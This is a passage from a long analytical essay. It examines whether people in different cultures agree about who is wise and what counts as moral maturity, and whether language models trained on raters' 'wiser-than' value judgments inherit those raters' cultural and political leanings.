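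The two dimensions were also correlated (0.69 across all participants), so a target who seemed reflective usually seemed considerate too. This may be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. The correlation ranged from 0.33 in Morocco to 0.88 in India, where participants barely distinguished the two.

### How similar were the rankings?

People in different regions rated the targets very similarly on reflection, with an average correlation of 0.97 between regions. The average correlation for Socio-Emotional Awareness was 0.81. The doctor and the scientist scored highest on reflection overall, the teacher and the fair person were near the top on awareness, and the 75-year-old scored high on both. The child scored lowest on both dimensions in every region.

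Including the child makes the regions look more alike. If two regions' placements of the other nine targets correlated at only 0.50, but both put the child five standard deviations below the average of those nine, the correlation over all ten would be 0.86. The child alone cannot explain the result for reflection, because with the same gap the other nine would still have to correlate at about 0.90 for the total to reach 0.97. The child stood out less on awareness. With a gap of three standard deviations, a total of 0.81 would mean about 0.64 for the other nine, so regions may have disagreed noticeably about which adults are attentive to feelings.

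Averaging hides even more disagreement. The smallest region, Morocco, had 181 participants. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that averages from two groups of that size would correlate at 0.97 even if the placements of two individuals correlated at only 0.15. The correlation of 0.97 is therefore compatible with people in the same region disagreeing about most of the targets.

We also don't know how well the participants represent their countries. These were convenience samples, meaning the researchers recruited people they could easily reach. The participants in Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru were university students. Women made up 24% of the Slovak sample and 71% of the Chinese one, and average age ranged from about 22 in South America to 42 in Japan and Korea. Such differences would normally make regions look less alike, so the similar results are somewhat reassuring. But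 the participants may have had years of schooling in common, which may make people more inclined to admire a scientist.

The questionnaire may have created some of the agreement, as Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone judged the same ten targets on characteristics the researchers had chosen. A Zulu participant who thought of a wise person as a healer or a village elder had to fit that idea into the categories of "religious person" and "75-year-old". Asking people to describe someone wise in their own words would be more likely to reveal cultural differences.

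Participants may also have agreed mainly about status. Higher-status targets consistently scored higher on reflection but not on awareness, and sociologists have long known that people in different countries rank occupations similarly by prestige. A one-sentence description of a doctor gives participants little information besides the job. In *Wisdom is a virtue*, Rudnev and Grossmann suggest that the dimensions reflect two basic needs, getting ahead and getting along, and that people who want to get ahead must recognise who is competent. If so, we would expect participants to rank the doctor near the top whether or not they had thought about wisdom.

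### Were caring people rated less wise?

Wisdom ratings correlated positively with both reflection (0.47) and awareness (0.23). But when the researchers held reflection constant, targets who seemed more attentive to feelings were rated slightly less wise (b = −0.15 for awareness, compared with 0.51 for reflection).

A positive correlation can turn negative in this way because the two dimensions overlap. If awareness correlated with wisdom only because aware people also seem reflective, the correlation should be about 0.69 × 0.47 = 0.32. The actual correlation was 0.23, so awareness must have been associated with something that lowered wisdom ratings. For example, participants considered the scientist and the teacher about equally reflective and the teacher more aware, yet they rated the scientist wiser.

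The effect also depended on how reflective the target was. The interaction between the dimensions was 0.09, so each extra unit of awareness changed the wisdom rating by roughly:

−0.15 + 0.09 × reflection

For a target of average reflectiveness, this is −0.15. It reaches zero when reflectiveness is about 1.7 units above average and is positive beyond that. Participants rated targets who seemed both reflective and aware as wisest, and unreflective targets with moderate awareness as least wise. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people may admire someone who gives indiscriminately or is ruled by emotion, but are unlikely to consider that person wise.

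The negative effect was significant in five regions (India, China, Japan and Korea, South Africa, and Slovakia) but not in the other three (North America, South America, and Morocco). This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if Eastern cultures put more weight on feeling. But participants in those five regions also distinguished least between the two dimensions, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 in the other three. When two measures are nearly the same, their separate effects must be estimated from the few cases where they differ. The regional pattern may therefore reflect how participants used the questionnaire more than what they thought of caring people.

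Another reason for caution is that the result rests on thousands of participants but only ten targets. Another thousand participants would show more precisely how people compare this scientist with this teacher, but not whether they would rate a nurse below an engineer. The correlations were also much closer together when participants rated how understanding the targets were (0.43 for reflection and 0.33 for awareness), so a developer who asked which value is more understanding, rather than wiser, might get a different ranking.

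### The wisest way to decide

Some of the same researchers later asked a question that comes closer to values. Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, gave 3,517 people in 12 countries up to six everyday dilemmas. In one, José has money from the sale of his grandfather's land and must choose between buying an orchard and buying a herd of animals for his family. Participants said which of four ways of deciding was the wisest and which they would use themselves. These are the ranges across the main samples:

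| Way of deciding | Called it the wisest | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking it through alone | 36–61% | 37–60% |
| Following a gut feeling | 15–36% | 23–40% |
| Taking friends' advice | 9–19% | 9–22% |
| Taking the most common advice from strangers | 3–16% | 2–12% |

The same option came first in most samples, but many individuals chose another. If 50% of people called deliberation the wisest, 25% intuition, 15% friends' advice and 10% the crowd's, two people picked at random would give the same answer only about 35% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone answered at random.

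The researchers had at first described each method as excluding the others, so taking friends' advice meant following it even against one's own reasoning, which makes asking friends sound foolish. They dropped this wording in a later round with six samples, and participants still considered deciding for oneself, by thought or by feeling, wiser than taking advice (a model-based estimate of 74% to 26%). People in two Indigenous communities in Ecuador and Peru gave similar answers in interviews.

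What people called wisest closely matched what they said they would do themselves. People may call wiser whatever they already prefer, or they may try to decide in the way they consider wise. However, group percentages can match even when individuals would not do what they called wisest.

Grossmann and colleagues also estimated the sources of variation in people's preferences between relying on themselves and taking advice. Differences between samples accounted for 3% of the variation, differences between individuals for 20% and differences between dilemmas for 8%. If judgments of wisdom vary in the same way, a developer will learn more by asking many people in one country than by asking a few people in each of many countries.

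Participants expected other people to differ from them. In several samples, including those from South Korea and Ecuador, they most often thought others in their culture would ask friends, though they would not do so themselves. Researchers who ask people to describe their culture's idea of wisdom may therefore find larger differences than researchers who ask for people's own opinions.

Recent work also compares how wisely people in different cultures reason, rather than whom they recognise as wise. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (2026), Chinese participants averaged 4.02 on a measure of wise reasoning and Americans 3.67. These averages are comparable only if people who reason equally well get the same score in both countries. The data only partly met that condition, so some of the gap may come from how people answered the questions.

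### From a wise doctor to a wise value

Suppose an old woman is dying and her son asks the doctor not to tell her. Two people who know the doctor well agree that the doctor is wise, since she is calm, experienced and slow to make up her mind. But one thinks honesty towards her patient should guide her, while the other thinks the family's wish to protect the mother should. The doctor can think logically, control her emotions and consider the son's perspective whichever value she follows, so agreeing that she is wise does not settle which value should guide her.

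Most of the characteristics that Rudnev and colleagues used describe how a person thinks rather than the values she chooses by. Some, such as "care for others' feelings" and "pay attention to what nature or divinity is telling them", could also appear on a values card, but the regions were least alike on these. They agreed less about which targets are attentive to feelings than about which are reflective, and the item on nature or divinity was one of the three whose loadings varied between regions. So people probably agree less about values than about who is wise.

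The Berlin criteria are even further from a ranking of values. Participants earn points for value relativism by accepting that people's values differ. Glück and colleagues give an example of a good answer about a married couple who disagree over work and family, which concludes, "There is never one person who is 'right' in such conflicts." Baltes and Staudinger add that wisdom does not make all values relative, since it includes a concern for the common good. Still, a participant who declared curiosity wiser than discipline could lose points on this criterion, although a moral graph requires that judgment. High agreement among Berlin raters shows that they can recognise someone who handles a conflict of values well, which they can do without agreeing on how the conflict should end.

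Asking about kinds of people also avoids the hardest cases. Hu and colleagues mention that Western and Chinese people both often name political leaders as examples of wisdom, such as Abraham Lincoln and Mao Zedong. People in two countries could agree entirely that great statesmen are wise and still strongly object to each other's choice of statesman.

Value transitions add a difficulty, because the rater has to judge whether someone has become wiser. *Wisdom Once Gained Is Not Easily Lost* cites research suggesting that North Americans often see wisdom as a fixed trait, while people in collectivistic cultures tend to see it as changeable. An American who thinks wisdom is fixed may doubt that one conversation about astronomy made anybody wiser, even while agreeing that curiosity is the better value. Raters in two countries could therefore give different answers about the same story even if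 they rank the values the same way.

There may also be no single ranking to agree on. Grossmann and Weststrate's review *Navigating the Unknown* treats proverbs, admired figures and rules of thumb as possible strategies. In their view, wisdom depends on recognising the limits of one's knowledge and seeing which strategy suits the situation. If they are right, people will agree more readily that a doctor was wise to be honest with a particular patient than that honesty is wiser than protecting the family. The contexts in a moral graph partly allow for this, but a context such as "when motivation is an issue" leaves out most of what a wise person would want to know.

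Researchers could test how far agreement about wise people extends to their values by varying only the doctor's value. Half the participants in each country would read that she told the patient the truth because she puts honesty first, and half that she kept silent because she puts the family first. If participants everywhere rated the honest doctor wiser, that would be evidence that they agree about the value. If they rated both equally wise, they would be responding to the doctor's calm and experience rather than her value.

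## Does moral maturity mean the same thing in different cultures?

Adults in very different cultures probably agree that crude moral reasons are immature, but they may not agree on what a fully mature person cares about. In studies across dozens of countries, the early stages in Kohlberg's theory of moral reasoning seem to appear in the same order almost everywhere. Reasoning from the highest stages is rare outside educated, urban groups. Hardly anyone has asked people in several cultures which reasons or values they consider more mature.

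The claim that Kohlberg's stages are universal may mean that people everywhere go through them in the same order, that every culture produces some people who reach the highest ones, or that people everywhere regard later stages as more mature. People in different countries will agree on which of two values is wiser only if they share an idea of what is more mature, and they could develop in the same order without sharing one. For example, children everywhere learn to talk before they learn to lie well, but few parents regard the later skill as better. People in a culture where nobody reasons at stage 5 could also admire such reasoning when they hear it.

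### Two reviews of the evidence

In 1985 the psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. According to *The Moral Development of the Child*, he concluded that the stages up to about stage 4 could be regarded as universal. Some of the researchers interviewed the same people again after several years and found that very few had skipped a stage or moved backwards.

Postconventional reasoning was much less widespread. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011) note in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* that it was absent from all eight tribal and village societies in Snarey's review. It appeared in many urban samples, including some from India and Taiwan.

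Small samples can miss a rare way of reasoning, but one missed in all eight societies would have to be very rare. If researchers interviewed only 12 adults in each society, and one adult in 20 reasoned postconventionally, the chance of finding no postconventional reasoners would be less than 1%. If one in 100 did, the chance would be 38%.

Gibbs, Basinger, Grime and Snarey published a second review in 2007, covering 75 studies from 23 countries. In these studies, people filled in a questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises, save a life or obey the law, and why. *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* summarises the result as evidence that the first four stages may be universal. The questionnaire does not score anything above stage 4, so the review adds no evidence about the highest stages. Many of the studies compared people of different ages at a single time,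 so they show that older people give later-stage reasons on average, but not that each person went through the stages in order.

The order of the lower stages therefore has good support, especially from studies that followed people over time. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded that the data met the criteria for a strict series of stages. Why the highest stages were absent in villages is harder to interpret, because the result could reflect how villagers reason or how researchers scored their reasoning.

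### Settling a dispute in Kokwet

*Social Roles and Moral Reasoning* (Harkness, Edwards and Super, 1981) argues that villagers really do reason differently, and have good reason to. It is a study of Kokwet, a community of 54 households in western Kenya whose people belong to the Kipsigis ethnic group. Police and courts handle serious crimes there, but neighbours meet to settle lesser disputes, and only public opinion enforces the settlements.

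In one case, two grown sons had beaten their father because he refused to share his land with them. The sons had violated his authority, but he had failed in his duty to provide for them. People in Kokwet hold meetings mainly to get those in such disputes living in peace again, so they consider each person's status and what each will accept, as well as what is fair.

Harkness and colleagues argue that Stages 5 and 6 presuppose a fixed code of law, formal courts and a government distinct from the people who run it. People who live with such institutions need principles for judging them. The elders of Kokwet had little use for such principles, since they could talk to everyone involved. On this account, postconventional reasoning is an adaptation to large societies with distant governments, and people who lack it are no less mature.

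### Reasons that scorers misplaced

Other researchers think that Kohlberg's scoring manual made villagers and non-Western participants look less mature than they were. *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of “Ethical Discourse”* (Edwards, 1985) gives an example from Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective communities. Some members defended their choices by appealing to the good of the community. Scorers first placed these arguments at stage 4, which is about keeping society in order, and later decided that they were fully postconventional. The speakers were appealing to an ideal by which one could judge the existing order, not defending that order, but their ideal was shared life instead of individual rights.

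Ann Tietjen and Lawrence Walker asked a village leader in Papua New Guinea about the Heinz dilemma, and his answer also fits the manual poorly. He said that if nobody had helped the man, the village had caused the problem, and it is hard to call a response that blames the community in this way less mature.

In Taiwan, scorers could not classify many answers. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* (Bedford and Yeh, 2019) reports that, in research in Chinese societies, most of the unscorable answers concerned filial piety, the Confucian duty to respect and care for one's parents. Sachdeva and colleagues mention a Taiwanese study in which people's scores could depend on whether they reasoned as a son or as a father. They also cite a study in India whose participants appealed to the unity of all life, including animals and plants, a principle Kohlberg had not discussed.

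Scorers can also misread an ordinary phrase. When a Kipsigis man says that a father "must educate" his son, he usually means that the father must pay the school fees. A scorer who thinks he means that fathers should guide their sons in life may assign a different stage. Harkness and colleagues had one of the researchers explain such phrases to the scorers, and still no man in Kokwet reached stage 5, so better translation alone will probably not eliminate the gap in scores.

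### A widow's dinner and a stolen train ticket

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) raise a deeper objection in *Culture and moral development*, arguing that people can reason in a principled way without starting from individual rights. They interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago. The Bhubaneswar participants came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families. The researchers described 39 acts and asked whether each was wrong, how serious it was, and whether people could change the rule against it.

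Both groups condemned a father who promises his son a pen for doing well in an exam and then doesn't give it to him. They disagreed about a widow who eats fish several times a week and a grown son who calls his father by his first name. Most people in Hyde Park considered these matters of taste or custom, while people in Bhubaneswar considered them wrong. People in Hyde Park condemned a husband who beats his wife for going to the cinema without permission, but many people in Bhubaneswar defended him.

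In Kohlberg's theory, people at the conventional level defend rules because their society has them, and people at the postconventional level appeal to principles that no society could abolish. People in Bhubaneswar fit neither description well, because they defended local customs as part of a moral order that a majority vote couldn't change. Shweder and colleagues argue that a morality based on such an order, and on duties instead of rights, can be as rational as Kohlberg's.

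Joan Miller and David Bersoff (1992) asked Indians and Americans to choose between justice and duties to other people. In one story, a man has to catch a train to bring the wedding rings to his best friend's wedding. He has no money for a ticket, but he could take one from a stranger's coat pocket. Across such stories, most Indians put the duty to the friend first and most Americans put justice first. Sachdeva and colleagues, citing a later article by Miller, report that 91% of Indian adults and 46% of Americans said the man should take the ticket. The Indians were just as likely as the Americans to call stealing wrong in general.

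In these figures, the two countries differ widely, but Americans also disagree with each other. Two Indians picked at random would agree about the ticket 84% of the time. Two Americans would agree only 50% of the time, barely more often than an American and an Indian (47%), so the majority view among Americans is a poor guide to what any particular American thinks.

Neither study had participants judge which answer was more mature. An Indian who would take the ticket might still think that returning it to the stranger is wiser, or that only an immature person would hesitate.

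### How stage theorists reply

Stage theorists can accept nearly all of these results, because the stages classify people's reasons rather than the side they take. Someone can take the ticket because his friend will owe him a favour, or because he believes everyone should be able to rely on those closest to them. So both countries could have the same mix of stages despite the difference of 91% to 46%.

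Elliot Turiel and two colleagues also argued that many of the disagreements between people in Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park are about facts. Some Hindus believed that fish stimulates sexual desire and that a widow who eats it will offend her husband's spirit. For someone who believes this, condemning the widow is an objection to harm, and Americans object to harm too. If Turiel is right, raters in two countries may give opposite answers about a value while agreeing about what matters.

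That reply is weaker for offensive acts that hurt nobody. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about such acts, including cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Sachdeva and colleagues report that poorer participants in both countries thought this was morally wrong, while richer participants in both did not. People can therefore agree more with others of their own class in another country than with people of a different class in their own.

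Edwards proposes revising the manual to address the complaints about scoring. Kohlberg's team had built its stage descriptions from interviews, so researchers could expand them with interviews from other cultures. Kohlberg conceded in 1983 that his dilemmas had neglected special duties to family, friends and one's own group. His colleague John Gibbs went further. He called stages 3 and 4 mature and argued that stages 5 and 6 are philosophical reflection on morality, which depends more on education and culture, rather than stages of development.

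Revising the manual is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers raise the score of any argument that seems wise to them, they will eventually find mature reasoning in every culture. They need evidence from outside the manual that the kibbutz members' argument is as mature as an appeal to rights. Asking people is the obvious way to get it.

### Whom do the neighbours respect?

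The closest thing to such evidence comes from Kokwet, where Harkness and colleagues interviewed six leaders, whose neighbours often asked them to settle disputes, and six other men of similar age, education, religion and wealth. They presented three dilemmas, including one about a boy called James, whose father promised that he could keep the money he earns but now asks for it. Ten of the men also named the men they considered the most respected and honest in the community. On average, they named each leader about five times and each of the other six men 0.5 times.

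In five of the six matched pairs, the leader scored higher on Kohlberg's scale. Across all 12 men, scores correlated at 0.72 with how often others had named each man. The two groups mostly took the same side in the dilemmas but gave different reasons. One leader said that a father knows his order is fair when his children willingly follow it. One of the other men said that James should hand over the money "because the father is a big person".

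Tietjen and Walker found a similar pattern among 22 men in Papua New Guinea. Leaders gave more stage 3 reasons, and other men gave more stage 2 reasons. This suggests that villagers in both Kenya and Papua New Guinea respect those who reason about the good of the group more than those who reason about immediate exchanges.

It is still weak evidence that people see later stages as more mature. With only 12 men, the correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.92. Selecting six of the most respected men also makes the correlation higher than one would expect in the whole community. The neighbours were judging men they had known for years, and a leader in Kokwet needs tact and skill with words, which may also raise his interview score. All 12 men scored between stages 2 and 4, so we can't tell from their neighbours' opinions whether a stage 5 argument would have impressed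 anyone.

A result from Ladakh, a Buddhist region in northern India, may suggest instead that moral maturity means different things in different cultures. Sachdeva and colleagues report that monks there scored lower than laypeople on Kohlberg's scale. If the laypeople regard monks as morally wiser, their idea of maturity differs from Kohlberg's, but it is a guess that they see monks this way. The researchers who found the difference concluded that Kohlberg's theory could not properly represent principles of cooperation and nonviolence.

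Boom's sorting task with Dutch and Russian students is the only study described here in which people from more than one country ranked moral reasons by wisdom. Both countries are European, and the task did not include duties to parents, the unity of life or any other principle outside Kohlberg's manual. The twelve-country wisdom study covered more countries but compared people rather than reasons. No published study appears to have asked people in several cultures to rank values by maturity.

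### Personal autonomy and duty to family

Suppose a company in Berlin offers a woman in Taipei a job just as her parents begin to need help. She used to make such decisions by asking what she owed her family, but now she asks what she thinks is worth doing, and she takes the job. Has she become wiser?

Someone raised in the liberal tradition may well say yes. In Kohlberg's theory, meeting family expectations is typical of stage 3, while people at the highest stage follow principles they have chosen for themselves. The woman has stopped letting her role as a daughter decide for her. Even if she had stayed in Taipei, a liberal might think it mattered that the decision was her own.

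Someone who thinks in Confucian terms may say that she has become less wise. Bedford and Yeh explain that Chinese children learn to judge their moral worth by how they treat their elders. Because their parents gave them life, children can never give back as much as they received, but they can return some of the care. A small child takes that care for granted. Growing up means noticing how much effort it took, so on this view a woman who asks first what she wants for herself has become less mature.

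The liberal and Confucian traditions both describe maturity as outgrowing something narrow. Liberals worry about people who depend on others' approval, while Confucians worry about people who think only of themselves.

Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of "wiser" doesn't settle the disagreement, because each side can claim that its value makes the other unnecessary. A liberal can say that a woman who thinks for herself will look after her parents if she finds it worthwhile, so she needs no separate duty. A Confucian can reply that good parents want their daughter to flourish, so a woman who understands what she owes them will also make something of her own life.

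The answer also depends on which form of each value a rater has in mind:

| Value | Cruder form | More considered form |
|---|---|---|
| Personal autonomy | Doing whatever I feel like | Living by principles I have thought through and would let others live by too |
| Duty to family | Obeying my parents because they rank above me | Caring for my parents out of gratitude for what they did for me |

The two forms of duty are based on Bedford and Yeh's distinction between authoritarian and reciprocal filial piety. They report that more educated people in Chinese societies tend to favour the reciprocal kind, and that belief in the authoritarian kind tends to go with anxiety and depression.

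Raters in Taipei and Chicago would probably agree that moving from the cruder to the more considered form of either value is a gain. They might also agree that a woman matures when she stops obeying her parents out of deference and starts living by principles she has thought through. But they could equally agree that a woman matures when she stops doing whatever she feels like and starts caring for her parents out of gratitude. A researcher could therefore find agreement across cultures that either autonomy or duty is wiser, by describing that value in its considered form and the other in its crude form. Disagreement is most likely when both values are described in their considered form, which is the comparison a developer most needs.

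Votes on which value is wiser are unlikely to split entirely by culture, with everyone in Taipei choosing one and everyone in Chicago the other. *Moral Development in Culture* notes that critics of the contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures argue that people everywhere value both autonomy and interdependence. In *Reasoning about Interpersonal Responsibility when Making Judgments*, 36 young adults considered conflicts between personal desires and the needs of a friend, spouse or relative, and the large majority put the other person first.

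In Kenya, Edwards asked people about Daniel, whose brother once paid for his schooling. The brother has had an accident and can't work, and Daniel can afford school fees for only one child, his own son or his brother's. Many people answered with a proverb, and the ones Edwards prints all advise looking after one's own first. A Kipsigis man of 75 said that if sparks land on you while you are holding a baby, you brush off your own sparks first, even if the baby is yours. Daniel has duties to family on both sides, so a card called "duty to family" would not help him choose.

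Moral views also vary with age and wealth within a country. *Moral reasoning among children in India* compared 144 younger and older children from richer and poorer families. Older children appealed more to duty and community than younger ones did, and richer children appealed more to autonomy than poorer ones did. If the same holds for adults, a developer who recruits well-off Indians to judge the woman in Taipei will find more support for her decision than there is in India as a whole.

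## Do models trained on such judgments take on the raters' views?

Models trained on wiser-than judgments would probably take on some of their raters' views, but nobody appears to have tested this. The best evidence comes from models trained on other kinds of ratings, such as how toxic a response is. In a 2025 experiment, models trained on liberals' ratings behaved slightly differently from models trained on conservatives' ratings, and there was a similar gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. A model also gets leanings from the text it first learned to predict and from its developer's instructions.

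### How a 69% majority becomes 99.9%

Suppose a developer has two replies to the parent whose son refuses to do his homework. Reply A draws on curiosity and reply B on discipline, and raters say which one rests on the wiser value. A reward model gives each reply a score. In the most common design, called the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between the scores:

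P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose 70% of raters lean towards curiosity and choose A nine times in ten, while the other 30% lean towards discipline and choose A only two times in ten. If the developer pools their answers, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of the time. The gap that produces 69% is the natural logarithm of 0.69 / 0.31, which is 0.80. The minority still has some influence, because the majority alone would have produced a gap of 2.20.

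The developer next trains the language model to write replies that score well, but subtracts a penalty for departing too far from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the ideal result of this training. For two replies it comes down to:

odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^(score gap / penalty weight)

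If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds of A over B after training are e^8, or about 3,000 to 1. The model then writes A more than 99.9% of the time and almost never expresses the view of the 30% of raters who favour discipline.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and the model gives only the majority's answer. Developers often stop training before the model reaches the result the formula predicts, so real models may keep more variety in their answers.

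The reward model also can't distinguish a divided group from an undecided one. If every rater chose A 69% of the time, the gap would again be 0.80, although nobody would favour discipline.

A moral graph would hide even more of the disagreement. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to train a model on one. Raters or a language model could score replies by how well they follow the top-ranked value for the context, or a reward model could learn from the graph directly, with the reply based on the wiser value always counting as the winner. Both methods treat a transition that 14 of 20 voters approved the same as one that all 20 approved. In the second method, the less wise value would never win in the training data, so the best fit would be an infinite score gap, which only the practical limits of training would prevent.

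### No test with wiser-than judgments

Klingefjord and colleagues show a conversation one of them had with GPT-4 about a child who doesn't want to take Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders. GPT-4 was told to look up suitable values cards and follow them, but nobody had trained it on the graph.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's WiseLLama-8B comes closest to being a model trained on such judgments. The institute collected harmful, emotionally heavy and exploratory questions, had a language model work out what deserved attention in each situation, and trained a small model on the resulting answers. WiseLLama-8B therefore learned a language model's idea of wisdom instead of the public's. The institute warns that values learned from synthetic data may not match real ethical considerations, and its description of the model includes no test of whose views the model favours.

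The institute hoped that people of every political group would consider a single model wise. Researchers could test how realistic that is by training four copies of one model. One copy would learn from Republicans' judgments of which value is wiser, and another from Democrats'. The other two would learn, again one per party, from the same people's judgments of which value they like more. If the two copies trained on judgments of wisdom resembled each other more than the other two did, asking about wisdom would have reduced the influence of the raters' politics.

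Experiments with other ratings are relevant in the meantime because a reward model is trained only on which option the raters chose, not on the question they were answering. If liberals and conservatives choose differently, models trained on their choices will tend to differ, whether the question was about wisdom, liking or harm. Research on the true self suggests that they would disagree about religion and sex, but much less about generosity.

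### Separate models for liberals and conservatives

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct experiment. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to questions about gender. The responses came from a model without safety filters, so many were potentially offensive. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

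The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and repeated each comparison with seven starting models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the responses that the trained models wrote:

| Groups | How their ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated responses 27% more emotionally aware | Liberals' models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
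| White and Black participants | Black participants rated responses 44% more emotionally aware | White participants' models scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |
| Women and men | Men rated responses 18% less toxic | Women's models scored 0.035 lower on toxicity |

Ali and colleagues describe the differences between models as about 3 to 5 percentage points. All three differences were statistically significant. The percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the rating scale.

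Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the responses than liberals did, but the models trained on conservatives' ratings showed less of it. Ratings from people who approve of most responses probably contain less information about what makes one response better than another. If so, a group that sees nearly every value transition as a gain in wisdom would have little influence on a model compared with a more selective group of the same size.

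The group differences were small compared with the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. People within each of the six groups also disagreed a good deal about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44), so no group had a single view for a model to learn.

Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge is a weakness. If it scores emotional awareness more as liberals would, models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher partly for that reason. Its scores matched human experts' scores 85% of the time, but this is reassuring only if the experts did not lean the same way.

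### Which groups do reward models resemble?

Developers rarely know or publish much about their raters, so other researchers have started from finished reward models and looked for groups whose opinions the models match. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven publicly available reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle then converted the scores into percentages, like poll results, and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

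The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South who had less formal education, and people with more extreme political views were among those they matched worst.

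Elle compared the models with survey respondents, not with the original raters, so these results do not show that less educated Southerners rated the training data. The method may also favour groups whose members disagree. If a reward model gives four answers almost equal scores, its percentages will all be close to 25%, which is closer to the spread of answers in a divided group than in a united one. People with extreme political views may answer more uniformly, so they could look badly represented even by a reward model that scores every answer equally.

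An average can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports tests of 27 reward models. Leading models favoured sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion but favoured stereotypical sentences about gender and professions, so their overall bias was close to zero. A model trained on wiser-than judgments might likewise favour conservative views on faith and liberal views on careers, so a developer would need to check it one value at a time.

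### Love or freedom

Christian and colleagues asked how much of a reward model's leaning comes from the language model it is built on. They studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One of their questions was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

In earlier work, several of the same researchers compared two reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, that one developer had trained on the same human preferences. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". The new study found the same pattern more broadly, with Llama-based reward models giving relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based ones to words about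 relationships, such as "friends". The original language models showed the same difference before any training on preferences.

They then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely close the gap. Even that was not enough for reward models based on Qwen, a third family of models, which leaned towards relationships even more than Gemma did.

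One-word answers are a crude measure of values, and the models the researchers trained themselves were small. Still, the contrast between achievement and relationships resembles the one between personal autonomy and duty to family, over which raters in Taipei and Chicago might disagree. The moral graph experiment produced at most 1,500 votes, under 2% of the number of comparisons Christian and colleagues needed. A reward model trained on so few votes could keep much of its original leaning. A developer could generate many more examples from the graph, but they would contain no additional human judgments.

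The starting model can also affect the result through the penalty for departing from it. The worked example assumed that the starting model wrote both replies equally often. If it wrote the curiosity reply only once in 10,000 times, the same training would raise that reply's share to only 23%, even though 69% of the raters' choices favoured curiosity.

Developers also usually train a model on example answers before they train it on comparisons. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through both stages and found that the example answers generally set a model's values and that the comparisons rarely changed them much. The people or models who write the examples may therefore have more influence on a model's values than the raters do.

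Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes comparing a model's moral judgments after each stage of training to find where its leanings come from. He also warns that a model may seem wise only because training has rewarded a calm, inclusive way of speaking. This is a particular danger when raters judge which of two values is wiser, since they may reward a wise tone regardless of the value behind it.

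### Raters can choose only from what they see

Even raters who agree completely may have little effect on a model if the options they choose between are too similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday requests. For example, someone struggling with a loss might receive a reply that affirms their faith or a secular one. The researchers wrote or selected the responses to cover two broad contrasts in values, traditional versus secular views and security versus self-expression.

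People in every country varied widely in what they chose. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular views and self-expression. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers took four answers from the same model, as developers often do to collect comparisons, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer.

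The researchers next tested whether training could overcome this. They used questions from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and language models. To simulate raters who all want the same thing, they had GPT-4o always choose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, beat their untrained versions on the chosen value only about as often as chance would predict. When the training answers instead came from one model asked to write four answers representing diverse values, the win rate rose to around 70–90%.

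The same could happen with wiser-than judgments. In the moral graph experiment, GPT-4 left a condition off the Christian participant's card, so nobody could vote on it, and no model trained on the votes could have learned it.

### Changing the instructions instead of the raters

A developer can also change a model's values by rewriting the principles it follows. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes two models, one trained on Anthropic's own principles and one on principles it gathered from the public through Pol.is. In this kind of training, a language model compares responses against the written principles, so human raters don't have to judge each response.

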